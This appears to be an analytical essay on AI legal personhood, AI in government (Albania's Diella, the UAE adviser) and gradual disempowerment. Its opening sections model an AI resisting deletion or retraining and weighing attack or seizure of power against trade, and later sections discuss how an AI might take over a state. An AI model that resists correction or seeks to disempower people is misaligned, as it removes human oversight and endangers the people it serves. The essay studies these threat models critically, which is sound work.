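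Salib and Goldstein consider an AI roughly as capable as people, with goals that partly conflict with its owner's. The law now treats such a system as property, so the owner may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would back the owner. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act first. They model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. A player's payoff is higher when it achieves more of its goals.

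| What happens | Payoffs under present law (AIs, humans) | Payoffs with contract rights and lasting trade (AIs, humans) |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Only the AIs attack | 5,000 and 0 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Only the humans attack | 0 and 5,000 | 0 and 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 and 3,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Under present law, humans and AIs face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. The humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000.

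A simple promise of peace would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein show how easily it fails. Suppose the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent fell from 5,000 to 3,999. People could then offer the AIs part of the 3,999 to accept being put to work. The AIs would prefer this to fighting only if they got more than 1,000, and the humans would prefer it to leaving the AIs alone only if they kept more than 3,000. Together they would need more than 4,000, so no split of 3,999 would satisfy both.

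Contracts are different because they create new value in small amounts. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Neither side has a reason to attack as long as it expects the other to keep trading.

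Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains possible, since a player that expects an attack still does better by attacking. They think rights would help here too, because a law that recognised an AI's contracts would be a public sign that people intended to trade.

The result depends on several assumptions. The model treats all humans as one rational player and all AIs as another, and trade has no known final round. An attacker always ends with a total of 5,000, even if years of trade have left much more to seize. The basic model also gives distant payoffs the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just require more trades, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each side values every round 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, less than the 5,000 from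 attacking. For trade to be worth more than attacking, the discount must be below 0.06% a round, or each trade must be worth more.

Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse than you at a job if your own time is worth more elsewhere. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which is better than people at everything. If it is short of computer chips, it may still pay people to maintain its servers, because running repair robots would use chips that could be finding primes. If it is short of energy, however, people compete with it for what it needs most, and it does better by seizing the power supply than by trading.

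Critics worry that property would let an AI become strong enough to win a conflict with people. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights matter mainly for AIs of middling power, because people can control weaker ones anyway and no law would restrain much stronger ones. For those in between, they say, conflict is nearly certain without rights, so the worst rights could do is postpone it until the AI is stronger. They would also make rights conditional on the AI not using its wealth to increase its ability to harm people.

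That reply depends on the assumption that conflict is otherwise nearly certain. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a similar contest in which peace can be stable as long as an AI expects to gain less by fighting than by cooperating with people who trust it. If that model is accurate, giving the AI wealth could improve its chances in a fight and end a peace that already existed. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) favours cooperation with AI but accepts that humans could no longer enforce an agreement once AI surpassed them.

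Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but the groups studied were all human, and none could copy its members at will.

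### Granting rights one at a time

Leibo and colleagues reject the choice between full personhood and none. They draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that communities often divide ownership into separate rights, so that someone may use a piece of land but not sell it. If personhood also consists of separate parts that solve different problems, a legislature can give each kind of AI only the useful parts. They suggest "sanctionability without suffrage", which would let a court penalise an AI that could not vote.

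Some of the rights that make up legal personhood are hard to separate. Salib and Goldstein start with the right to make contracts, but they conclude that an AI would also need the right to own property, or anyone could take its earnings, and the right to sue people who damage it, or they could threaten it into a bad bargain. Salib and Goldstein would also give it fair court procedures, but no right to reproduce, improve itself or keep its workings private. Foreign residents can enforce contracts in countries where they cannot vote, which shows that such limits can last.

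Rights can also spread beyond their original purpose. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that companies may spend unlimited sums on independent political advertising, so Brakel's description of companies' "thin" personhood as stopping well short of free speech is wrong about the United States. Harari noted that Milei's companies would be able to donate to political campaigns. A legislature that wanted to give an AI only commercial rights would need to say so expressly, and American courts might not uphold every limit if the AI acted through an ordinary company.

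Different arguments for personhood can require incompatible rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI will keep the peace only if it has inalienable ownership of the computers it needs and of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. But Milei's argument depends on creditors being able to take an AI-run company's assets. Under the scheme in *Against Coercion*, creditors who won a lawsuit against an AI could take nothing from it if it owned only its weights and the computers it needed.

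### Which copy is the person?

A company with a thousand employees is one legal person, but it is unclear how many a thousand copies of an AI would count as. Brakel considers this the main difference between AI and every earlier kind of legal person. If each copy counted separately, an AI with a vote could win an election by copying itself, and one with a right to free speech could flood public debate at almost no cost.

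Punishment is just as difficult. Suppose one of a thousand identical copies of an AI defrauds a bank's customer. Deleting only that copy may achieve nothing, because the others have the same goals and might do the same, but deleting all of them would punish 999 that had done nothing. Brakel adds that nobody knows whether a fine or the threat of being switched off affects an AI the way a fine or prison affects a person.

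To settle the question of identity, Leibo and colleagues propose giving each AI person a stable "address", such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, so that others can find it and hold it to its obligations. The legal person would be the registered entry with its account, and copies of the model would resemble a company's staff. This works for debts, because a creditor needs only the account. It would not stop a model that committed fraud from running under a new entry, unless the registrar could tell which model was behind each one. Salib and Goldstein's proposed ban on reproduction would depend on similar checks.

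### Interests and imitation

Another argument for personhood is moral rather than commercial. If a being can suffer, its interests matter morally, and legal standing is an important way to protect them. Some AI systems may one day be able to suffer, so people may then owe them legal standing. Brakel opposes AI personhood but quotes the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that makes this argument and points to how groups of people lived better after gaining legal rights.

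People already respond to AI systems as if they had feelings. Early in 2026, users campaigned to stop OpenAI from replacing its 4o model, and Brakel reports that more than a hundred people attended a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Chesterman warns against taking such reactions as evidence that the systems have feelings. In the 1960s, users of Eliza, a simple program that imitated a therapist, often believed that it understood them even after learning that it only rephrased their words. Modern systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they can produce convincing descriptions of feelings whether or not they have any. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, wants AI agents to have "no more rights or freedoms than a laptop computer", according to Daily Maverick.

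The point about imitation is sound, but it isn't enough to establish Suleyman's conclusion. It shows that an AI's words are poor evidence of feelings, but leaves open whether the AI has them. It is also irrelevant to the commercial arguments, because companies can own property without having feelings.

A stronger objection is that a being can have legal protection without being a legal person, as animals do under cruelty laws. Chesterman thinks similar laws could protect social robots, if only for the sake of the people who care about them. Supporters of standing can reply that protection is often weak when the victim cannot go to court. Salib and Goldstein mention factory farming, which is legal and common although many animals can suffer. A guardian with a right to sue, like the one New Zealand gave the Whanganui River, would address this weakness without letting an AI run a business.

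Salib and Goldstein would prefer to avoid the moral question. They expect an argument from human safety to be more popular, because scientists disagree about what consciousness is and people are reluctant to grant rights that require them to give something up. The public may not be receptive to either argument. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered American voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

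### Whether to wait

Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make an AI a legal person, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He considers two grounds for doing it. One is usefulness, but he thinks existing law can deal with the accountability problems that AI creates in the near term. The other is moral worth, but he sees no evidence that any system is conscious. He would reconsider if an AI showed lasting consciousness, empathy and accountability.

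Salib and Goldstein object to delay because legal change is slow. If legislators wait until an AI is powerful enough to bargain with, they may not have time to create the courts and rules that would make a bargain credible. This is a good reason to draft such rules early, but a weaker reason to enact them now, because Salib and Goldstein also say that rights make little difference for systems people can still reliably control, and they count today's AI among those systems.

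Chesterman suggests that, for now, a legislature could let AI systems act for people in areas such as trading and logistics, but never in the systems' own names. Businesses could then use these systems widely while a human or company remained liable for each one.

It is harder for a country to wait if others do not. Chesterman expects that if one state made AI systems legal persons, others would probably recognise them, much as they recognise foreign companies. A country that delays its own decision on personhood therefore still has to decide how to treat AI systems that are legal persons abroad. Utah's ban has already settled that question for the state's courts and officials.

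## What it would take for an AI to hold sovereign power

An AI that could own property and sue would still answer to the courts of the country where it did so. To hold sovereign power, it would need authority that no court could override. It might get this by founding its own state or by becoming the highest authority in an existing one.

### Founding a state

The usual legal test for statehood comes from the Montevideo Convention, a treaty that countries in the Americas signed in 1933. Article 1 says a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. An AI might conceivably act as a government, but it would have no population or territory of its own. Its computers would be in a country that could tax them, search them or cut off their power.

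Sealand, a wartime gun platform in the North Sea, failed this test. A British family occupied it in 1967 and declared it independent. In 1978 a court in Cologne held that it was not a state, because an artificial platform is not territory and the people with Sealand passports did not live together as a community. A company called HavenCo later ran servers there, but hosting an AI on them would not have brought the AI any closer to having a state.

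An AI that took over an existing country would avoid this problem, since the people and the land would already be there. The Convention does not require a government to be human, and a state normally survives a change of government, even an unlawful one.

Other countries would still have to decide whether to deal with the new government. Under Article 3 of the Convention, a state's political existence doesn't depend on recognition by other states, but recognition has large practical effects. In a 2021 case over about $1.9 billion of Venezuelan gold in the Bank of England, the UK Supreme Court held that British judges had to accept the British government's recognition of Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's president, although his rival, Nicolás Maduro, controlled the country. An AI government could run a country and still be unable to use reserves held abroad. It would also have difficulty making treaties,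 because the international rules on making them refer to the "person or persons" who represent a state.

### Office and obedience

National constitutions are much stricter than international law about who may govern. The president of the United States must be a natural-born citizen aged at least 35. In Albania, ministers must be eligible for election to parliament, and only citizens are eligible.

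A parliament can sometimes change such rules. In Albania this takes two-thirds of the 140 members, or 94 votes, and the governing Socialist Party has 83 seats. But an AI minister would still be far from sovereign unless the amendment also protected it from any later amendment. Germany's constitution rules out such an amendment altogether, because it provides that all state authority comes from the people and forbids any amendment that affects this principle.

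Even a valid constitutional grant of power to an AI would achieve little if officials ignored it. In August 1991 the Soviet Union's vice-president, defence minister and security chief announced that they and their allies had taken charge. Troops in Moscow did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. An AI would likewise depend on soldiers, police officers and tax collectors to carry out its orders, unless machines had taken over their work.

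### Albania's virtual minister

The best-known case of an AI in government is Albania's Diella. It began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as the minister responsible for public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods and services. He promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". The law firm McCarthy Tétrault called Albania the first country to appoint an AI system to a cabinet-level position (*Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, 2025).

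President Bajram Begaj's decrees did not do that. On 12 September 2025 he appointed Rama, and Article 2 of the decree made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of Diella. Three days later Begaj appointed 16 ministers, and Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* confirms that Diella was not among them. The Albanian Government lists the system only in the entry for Rama. When journalists asked Begaj about the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, as Newsday (2025) reported. His office explained that Article 2 assigned a function to the prime minister, who met the constitutional conditions for office, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*

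On 18 September the government played a three-minute speech by Diella's avatar in parliament. The speech included the claim that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). It also included an admission that Diella had no citizenship, which is a more serious legal obstacle than its lack of a human body. Opposition members banged on their tables and boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes.

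Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party then asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mentioned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama responsibilities that neither the constitution nor any statute provided for. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) explains that the court did not examine the merits. The disputed provisions concerned one named person and set no general rules, so the court could not review them in the abstract. The members also lacked standing to bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed.

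The court nevertheless described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes its conclusion that the constitutional rules on who may be a minister therefore do not apply to Diella. The court added that Diella is not a ministry either, since it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. This clears up a confusion in English versions of the decree, some of which refer to a virtual "minister" and others to a "ministry".

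Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have ruled on the merits, because a minister must be a natural person who takes political and legal responsibility for decisions. In their view, presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image and conflicted with the law on how the government is organised. The majority left Rama free to keep using the title, but neither side accepted that software could hold the office.

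El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that the opposition had also asked whom the police would arrest if the virtual minister enabled a fraud, and suggested the programmer. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports the court's general answer that responsibility always stays with the body or official to whom the law gives the power, and that technology is no excuse for avoiding it. The court also held that a technological tool cannot create, extend or transfer public powers. The purchasing authority and its officials must therefore answer for the award of a procurement contract, whatever Diella recommended.

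### What Diella decides

The plan that McCarthy Tétrault describes would give Diella four tasks: helping draft the terms of reference, specifying who may bid, setting price limits, and checking that bidders' documents are complete and valid. A human procurement expert would review Diella's recommendations at each stage. Rama said that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella.

Diella had not reached even this role by early 2026. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described it in February as still a chatbot, and the computing expert Besmir Semanaj told Shehu that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. In November, Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said the government was ready to begin building its electronic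 platform and that Diella was "being prepared" to help at every stage. He again promised that people would make the decisions.

24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduces figures from a video of Diella at the presentation. The newest version handled about 20,000 interactions a day, and the assistant had helped to issue more than 160,000 documents since January 2025. These are the government's own figures for the public-services website, and there is still no public evidence that Diella has awarded a contract.

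If Diella does gain influence over contracts, the people who maintain it will matter more than its title. Its speech to parliament said that, unlike humans, it had no relatives to favour. But Kayser-Bril warns in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that officials could hide corruption behind a system nobody can audit, since someone could alter its code or training data to favour a bidder without leaving a trace. In December 2025 a court placed senior officials of the agency that runs Diella under house arrest in an investigation into alleged tender-rigging. The allegations do not concern contracts that Diella awarded, but they make it harder to believe that moving decisions into the agency's software would by itself stop corrupt people from influencing those decisions.

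Diella's face and voice belong to the actor Anila Bisha. In December 2024, Bisha signed a one-year contract that, she says, covered only the website's assistant. In February 2026, she asked an administrative court to stop the government from using her face and voice for a minister. She is suing the Council of Ministers, the agency, the company that helped produce the avatar, and Rama for €1 million in damages. The government called the lawsuit "meaningless", according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026).

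### The Emirati adviser and the AI candidates

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. The system would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies. He said it would analyse decisions as the cabinet made them and give technical advice, but he did not mention a vote or any power to issue orders.

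The Emirati constitution requires ministers to be citizens. The cabinet decides by a majority of its members, and above it is the Federal Supreme Council, which consists of the rulers of the seven emirates. Formally, the AI system ranks far below the country's highest authority. Outsiders would find its actual influence hard to measure because the constitution makes the cabinet's deliberations secret. If ministers routinely approved its advice, it could gain considerable control without having any formal authority.

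The "AI candidates" who have run for elected office have been humans who said they would rely on software. Kayser-Bril recounts that Andrew Gray, a lawyer who promised to be guided by a program called Polis, won 99 votes in a parliamentary by-election in northern England in 2023. Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and planned to let a chatbot make his decisions, won 327. Either man would have held the office himself and could have ignored the software. A Russian campaign to run the virtual assistant Alisa for president in 2018 apparently never submitted a candidacy. In his June 2026 reply to Harari, President Milei recalled an Isaac Asimov story about a politician who may be a robot and asked, "Why not try with the robot politician?" Under present constitutions, a robot would usually be ineligible because it is not a citizen.

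### From company-state to "AI-state"

Harari fears that AI could gain power less directly. In the Financial Times article that Milei was answering, he argued that legal personhood for AI-run companies would give them a "master key" to the financial, economic and political systems. The result could be an "AI-state", which the Buenos Aires Times (2026) quotes him as defining as "a country whose inhabitants could be governed by non-human corporations". In this scenario, companies managed by AI agents would buy, hire, invest, sue and donate until they governed in effect, without anyone declaring an AI sovereign. Unlike human executives, the agents could not be deterred by the threat of prison.

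The Dutch East India Company, his historical model, had many more rights than an ordinary company. In 1602 the States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, chartered the company and gave it a 21-year monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The charter also let it make treaties with Asian rulers in the name of the States General, build forts, and appoint governors, soldiers and judges. The company used these powers to wage war. Its governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, led the 1619 attack on Jayakarta. The company then ruled its growing Asian territories from its new capital, Batavia (today's Jakarta), for almost two centuries.

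An AI-run company formed under ordinary company law would start with none of these powers.

| Power | The Dutch East India Company | An AI-run company | What a state would have to do, or fail to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly of trade | Held it under the charter | Has to compete | Grant a monopoly, or fail to break one up |
| Treaties | Made them in the name of the States General | Can make only contracts | Let the company sign for the state; other governments would have to accept its signature |
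| Armed force | Had forts, warships and soldiers | Can at most hire licensed guards | Permit a private army, or fail to disarm one |
| Courts and governors | Appointed its own | Can set staff rules and use arbitration with those who agree to it | Hand over policing and justice, or stop providing them |
| Rule over territory | Conquered Jayakarta and governed from Batavia | Can own land, but under the state's laws | Give up governing the land, or lose it by force |

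In his reply, which the Presidencia de la Nación published, Milei goes beyond this difference and claims that only governments command a monopoly of power and that an incorporated company "will never hold that monopoly". The table supports him in part, because every step requires a state to act or fail to act. But "never" is too strong, because the Dutch state gave these powers away to get a weapon against Spain and Portugal that the company's investors would pay for.

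At Jayakarta, the company held powers that the Dutch state had consented to but the local ruler had not, and the ruler could not keep the company out. The same could happen today if a powerful country chartered AI-run companies and a weaker one could not enforce its laws against them. Milei's assurance that a court can dissolve a company or seize its assets is much less reassuring where courts can't reach the company's owners, servers or money.

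Withdrawing consent can also be expensive. In 2013 Honduras passed a law allowing special zones with their own rules and administration, and investors used it to set up Próspera on the island of Roatán. People founded the zone, and Honduran criminal law still applied there. After the Honduran Congress repealed the law in 2022, the company behind Próspera brought an international arbitration claim for nearly $11 billion. The Dutch East India Company was hard to supervise from the Netherlands because letters to or from Batavia took more than half a year, and its directors often learned of a war long after it had begun. The Dutch state repeatedly renewed the company's charter, and when it took over the company in the 1790s, it also took on the company's debts.

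A company run by AI could gain the political influence Harari describes without holding any of the powers in the table. If it paid for enough election campaigns, it might get the laws it wanted while ministers kept all their formal authority. That would be a serious failure of government, but the company would not be sovereign as long as voters could replace the ministers and a new parliament could repeal the laws. Companies run by people can buy influence in the same way, and limits on political donations would restrain both. Harari's argument therefore supports such limits better than it supports the forecast that company registration will lead to AI rule. When the Buenos Aires Herald covered the dispute, no country had yet implemented a comprehensive legal framework for fully autonomous companies, so there is no record of how they behave.

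### States as artificial agents

The political theorist David Runciman thinks people already live under artificial agents. In *The Handover* (2023), he starts from Thomas Hobbes, who described the state in 1651 as an "artificial man". People built states and companies to do what individuals could not, such as keeping promises and carrying debts for longer than a human lifetime. These bodies make decisions through rules and procedures, which may produce results that none of their members would have chosen. Runciman therefore regards AI as a third kind of artificial agent, and is especially concerned with how it will combine with the states and companies that already hold power.

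In *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (The Irish Times, 2026), the columnist Mark O'Connell similarly argues that companies already operate as "non-human intelligences", because they pursue profit for shareholders whatever harm this does to people. If he and Runciman are right, Harari's non-human rulers would be less new than they sound. An AI could also gain power by doing more and more of a state's work, without replacing the state.

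One objection is that states and companies are made of people. Kayser-Bril argues that a state is not a machine, and notes that Hobbes himself recognised how much it depends on people to keep it running. A government depends on officials to carry out its orders, and they can refuse, leak the orders or resign, as the plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup found. An AI that carried out its own decisions would not face this resistance.

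Officials rarely refuse to carry out ordinary rules, even ones they dislike, as Runciman could reply. But refusal matters most when an order is extreme. A government that needs 5,000 clerks to collect an unlawful tax will fail if enough of them stay at home. If software collects the tax and a dozen engineers maintain it, only those dozen can refuse.

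## The argument that AI will make human institutions obsolete

Some people who predict that AI will make human institutions obsolete expect it to govern better than people can, which would leave officials and parliaments with little to do. Others expect governments and companies to carry on, perhaps more efficiently than before, but to stop serving people they no longer need. Both predictions could come true together, for example if a state collected its taxes without error but spent very little of the money on its citizens.

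### Whether AI would govern better than people

The case for AI's competence is strongest where governing means finding patterns in records. The legal philosopher John Danaher gives the example of tax evasion in *The Threat of Algocracy*. Revenue agencies are often short of staff, and their officials can miss connections between separate sets of financial data. An algorithm can search all the data without tiring and recommend whom to audit. Danaher adds that algorithms already predict outcomes better than human experts in some fields.

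Advocates also argue that software is fairer than human officials. Albania's prime minister made this argument when he promised procurement free of corruption. Danaher discusses a similar argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who says that officials choosing whom to search for weapons may be unconsciously biased against a minority, and that an automated system could leave that bias out. Zarsky suspects that some members of the majority dislike automated profiling because they expect human officials to go easier on them. Danaher doesn't fully accept Zarsky's argument that automation removes bias, since programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful designers could reduce them.

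Danaher accepts these benefits but argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even when the decisions are good. Legitimate decisions, he says, must allow people to participate in them and understand them, and this reliance reduces both participation and understanding. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit how people can take part in them, even if humans still sign every decision.

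He illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. A traditional warehouse keeps books with books, so workers can learn where things are. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space. This wastes less room, but workers can't find anything without the software's directions. They know why the system exists, but none could follow in detail how it works.

Suppose that tax officials choose 1,000 returns to audit and find 300 evaders, while an algorithm chooses 1,000 and finds 600. Using the algorithm brings in more money and subjects 400 honest people to audits instead of 700. But an honest shopkeeper whom it selects three years in a row can't find out which of her figures led to the audits. Danaher thinks that because the state can force her to comply, it owes her a chance to examine and challenge the factors the algorithm uses, not just an explanation that it selects likely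 evaders. He expects this to be difficult because companies and agencies keep their algorithms secret, programmers often can't tell why a system that learns from data produced a result, and each new program runs on top of many others.

Human officials also act on hunches they cannot explain, so the comparison with them is less one-sided than this suggests. A legislature could let an algorithm choose whom to audit but require an official to give reasons before imposing a penalty. Danaher considers this kind of human review but doubts that it or any other single remedy would be enough, though a combination might be. He also rejects dismantling such systems, because that would sacrifice their benefits.

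Volkov (2025) replies in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads rulers to violate their duties to the public or the public's rights. Volkov doubts that algorithms have such duties in the relevant sense, and concludes that critics need a different argument against rule by algorithm. His reply matters most for a system with no humans in charge, because officials who choose to use an algorithm still have their own duties. Albania's Constitutional Court held this when it placed responsibility for Diella's work on the officials with the legal power to decide.

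Competence is also specific to a task. An algorithm may predict which companies will evade tax, but its predictions can't determine how much tax they ought to pay or whether a hospital deserves the money more than a school. People disagree about those questions because they want different things. So although AI's competence is a good reason to use it in a tax office, it is a poor reason to do without a parliament.

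### What keeps institutions serving people

People could slowly lose influence to AI, a process called gradual disempowerment, even if AI neither governs well nor seeks power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think it may matter more that institutions have always needed human work and thought to function.

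In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of national output. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay for it because she is paid for her own work. Governments also have reason to look after their citizens, because they need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even a dictator needs police officers who turn up for work. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A country that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

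Their argument depends on three more premises: that AI can replace what people contribute, that competition will reward whoever replaces them, and that losing influence over the economy, culture or the state will worsen the loss of influence over the other two. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people live comfortably but no longer direct anything important, and a severe one, in which they cannot afford food or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. They think the severe outcome could lead to human extinction, and they say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

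Governments support people for reasons other than their usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in the military, yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending in most rich countries. Pensioners vote, and younger workers support them partly because they expect to retire themselves. People without work in an automated economy would also have votes, but the owners of AI companies would have no similar reason to expect that they would one day need the same support.

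### A state that lives on AI profits

In a hypothetical country, 10 million workers each earn $40,000 a year and pay a quarter of it in tax. Companies that build AI or do most of their work with it make $50 billion in profit and pay a fifth of it in tax. AI then replaces 8 million of the workers, and these companies' profits rise to $500 billion. Tax rates and the remaining workers' pay stay the same.

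| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | $400 billion | $80 billion |
| AI companies' profits | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Tax revenue | $110 billion | $120 billion |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 91% | 17% |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of workers refuse to pay | 9% | 2% |
| Revenue lost if companies earning half the profits leave | 5% | 42% |

The state has become slightly richer, but its incentives have changed. Suppose better schools would cost $2 billion a year and raise wages by 5%. Before automation, the higher wages would bring in $5 billion in extra tax each year. After automation, they would bring in $1 billion, so the treasury would lose money on the schools. A tax strike by workers would barely affect the budget, while a few companies could cause a crisis by threatening to move.

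Even the extra revenue is uncertain. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites researchers who warn that companies can avoid corporate income tax by shifting profits and intellectual property abroad. If the companies in the example reported 40% of their profits abroad, revenue would fall to $80 billion, well below its original level. The problem is worse for a country that buys its AI from foreign companies. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country in that position, such as the United Kingdom, where much of the profit from AI goes to owners overseas.

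One response is to tax the use of AI, often by the token, the small unit of text by which companies charge. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* describes several American proposals from 2026. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggested a 10% surcharge on token charges, reserved for displaced workers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a 3% levy on revenue from the use of models. Such a tax is harder to avoid by moving profits, but a state that relied on it would still depend on AI companies more than on its people.

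The government could pay each of the 8 million displaced workers $5,000 a year with a third of its $120 billion. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. It relieves poverty by making people depend on a state that no longer needs them, so their welfare then depends on their control of the state. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which advocates a form of AI-run company called the A-corp, replies that the returns from automation have to go somewhere and that the remedies for disempowerment will be political. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address Kulveit and colleagues' worry that political remedies might no longer work.

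People could instead own the companies. After tax, the AI companies in the example keep $400 billion. If the original 10 million workers owned them in equal shares and the companies paid out all of that money, each worker would receive $40,000 a year, the same as the old wage. A state could approximate this with a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on its citizens' behalf. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* cites work by the economist Giacomo Corneo showing that such a fund could share out the returns on capital without very high income taxes.

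The result depends on who owns what when automation arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models this with a number, λ, which measures how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount, as if each worker received a machine to do her old job. If λ is 1, shares are proportional to wealth, so a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour and a household with no wealth gets none. Most people have little wealth apart from their ability to work, so a λ near 1 would leave many of them with almost nothing without a policy to prevent it.

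Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that ownership would preserve people's power for long. They cite an essay by Beren Millidge that gives the example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of what was valuable when the industrial revolution began but still lost influence to entrepreneurs who built new industries. The aristocrats remained wealthy for generations, however, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose political power than that they will end up poor.

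### What oil wealth has done to states

Some governments already live on income that requires few workers, usually from oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in this respect. According to the "resource curse" hypothesis, states rich in natural resources tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. Drago and Laine suggest that automation could do the same to advanced economies, an effect they call the "intelligence curse".

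Researchers disagree about how strong the resource curse is. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross's *The Big Oil Change* (2014) re-examined the same data and found that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over the oil profits that foreign companies had kept. If that is right, oil's effect on democracy depends less on whether a country has oil than on whether its government receives the money, which fits the argument about AI taxes.

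Oil-rich governments also differ widely in how they treat their people. *Position* (2026), which argues for an early tax on tokens, states that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, in *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), contrast Oman with Equatorial Guinea, an African dictatorship that had a similar resource income of about $8,000 a person. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money.

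Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Rulers who feared an uprising paid for hospitals and schools, while those who didn't fear one kept the money. This suggests that people who couldn't revolt could not count on a ruler's generosity. AI might be more dangerous than oil because it could also reduce the threat of revolt. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments detect unrest early and to replace some of the soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) cites a formal model of the choice between sharing wealth, regulating automation and repressing the public, in which automation and repression each make the other more worthwhile.

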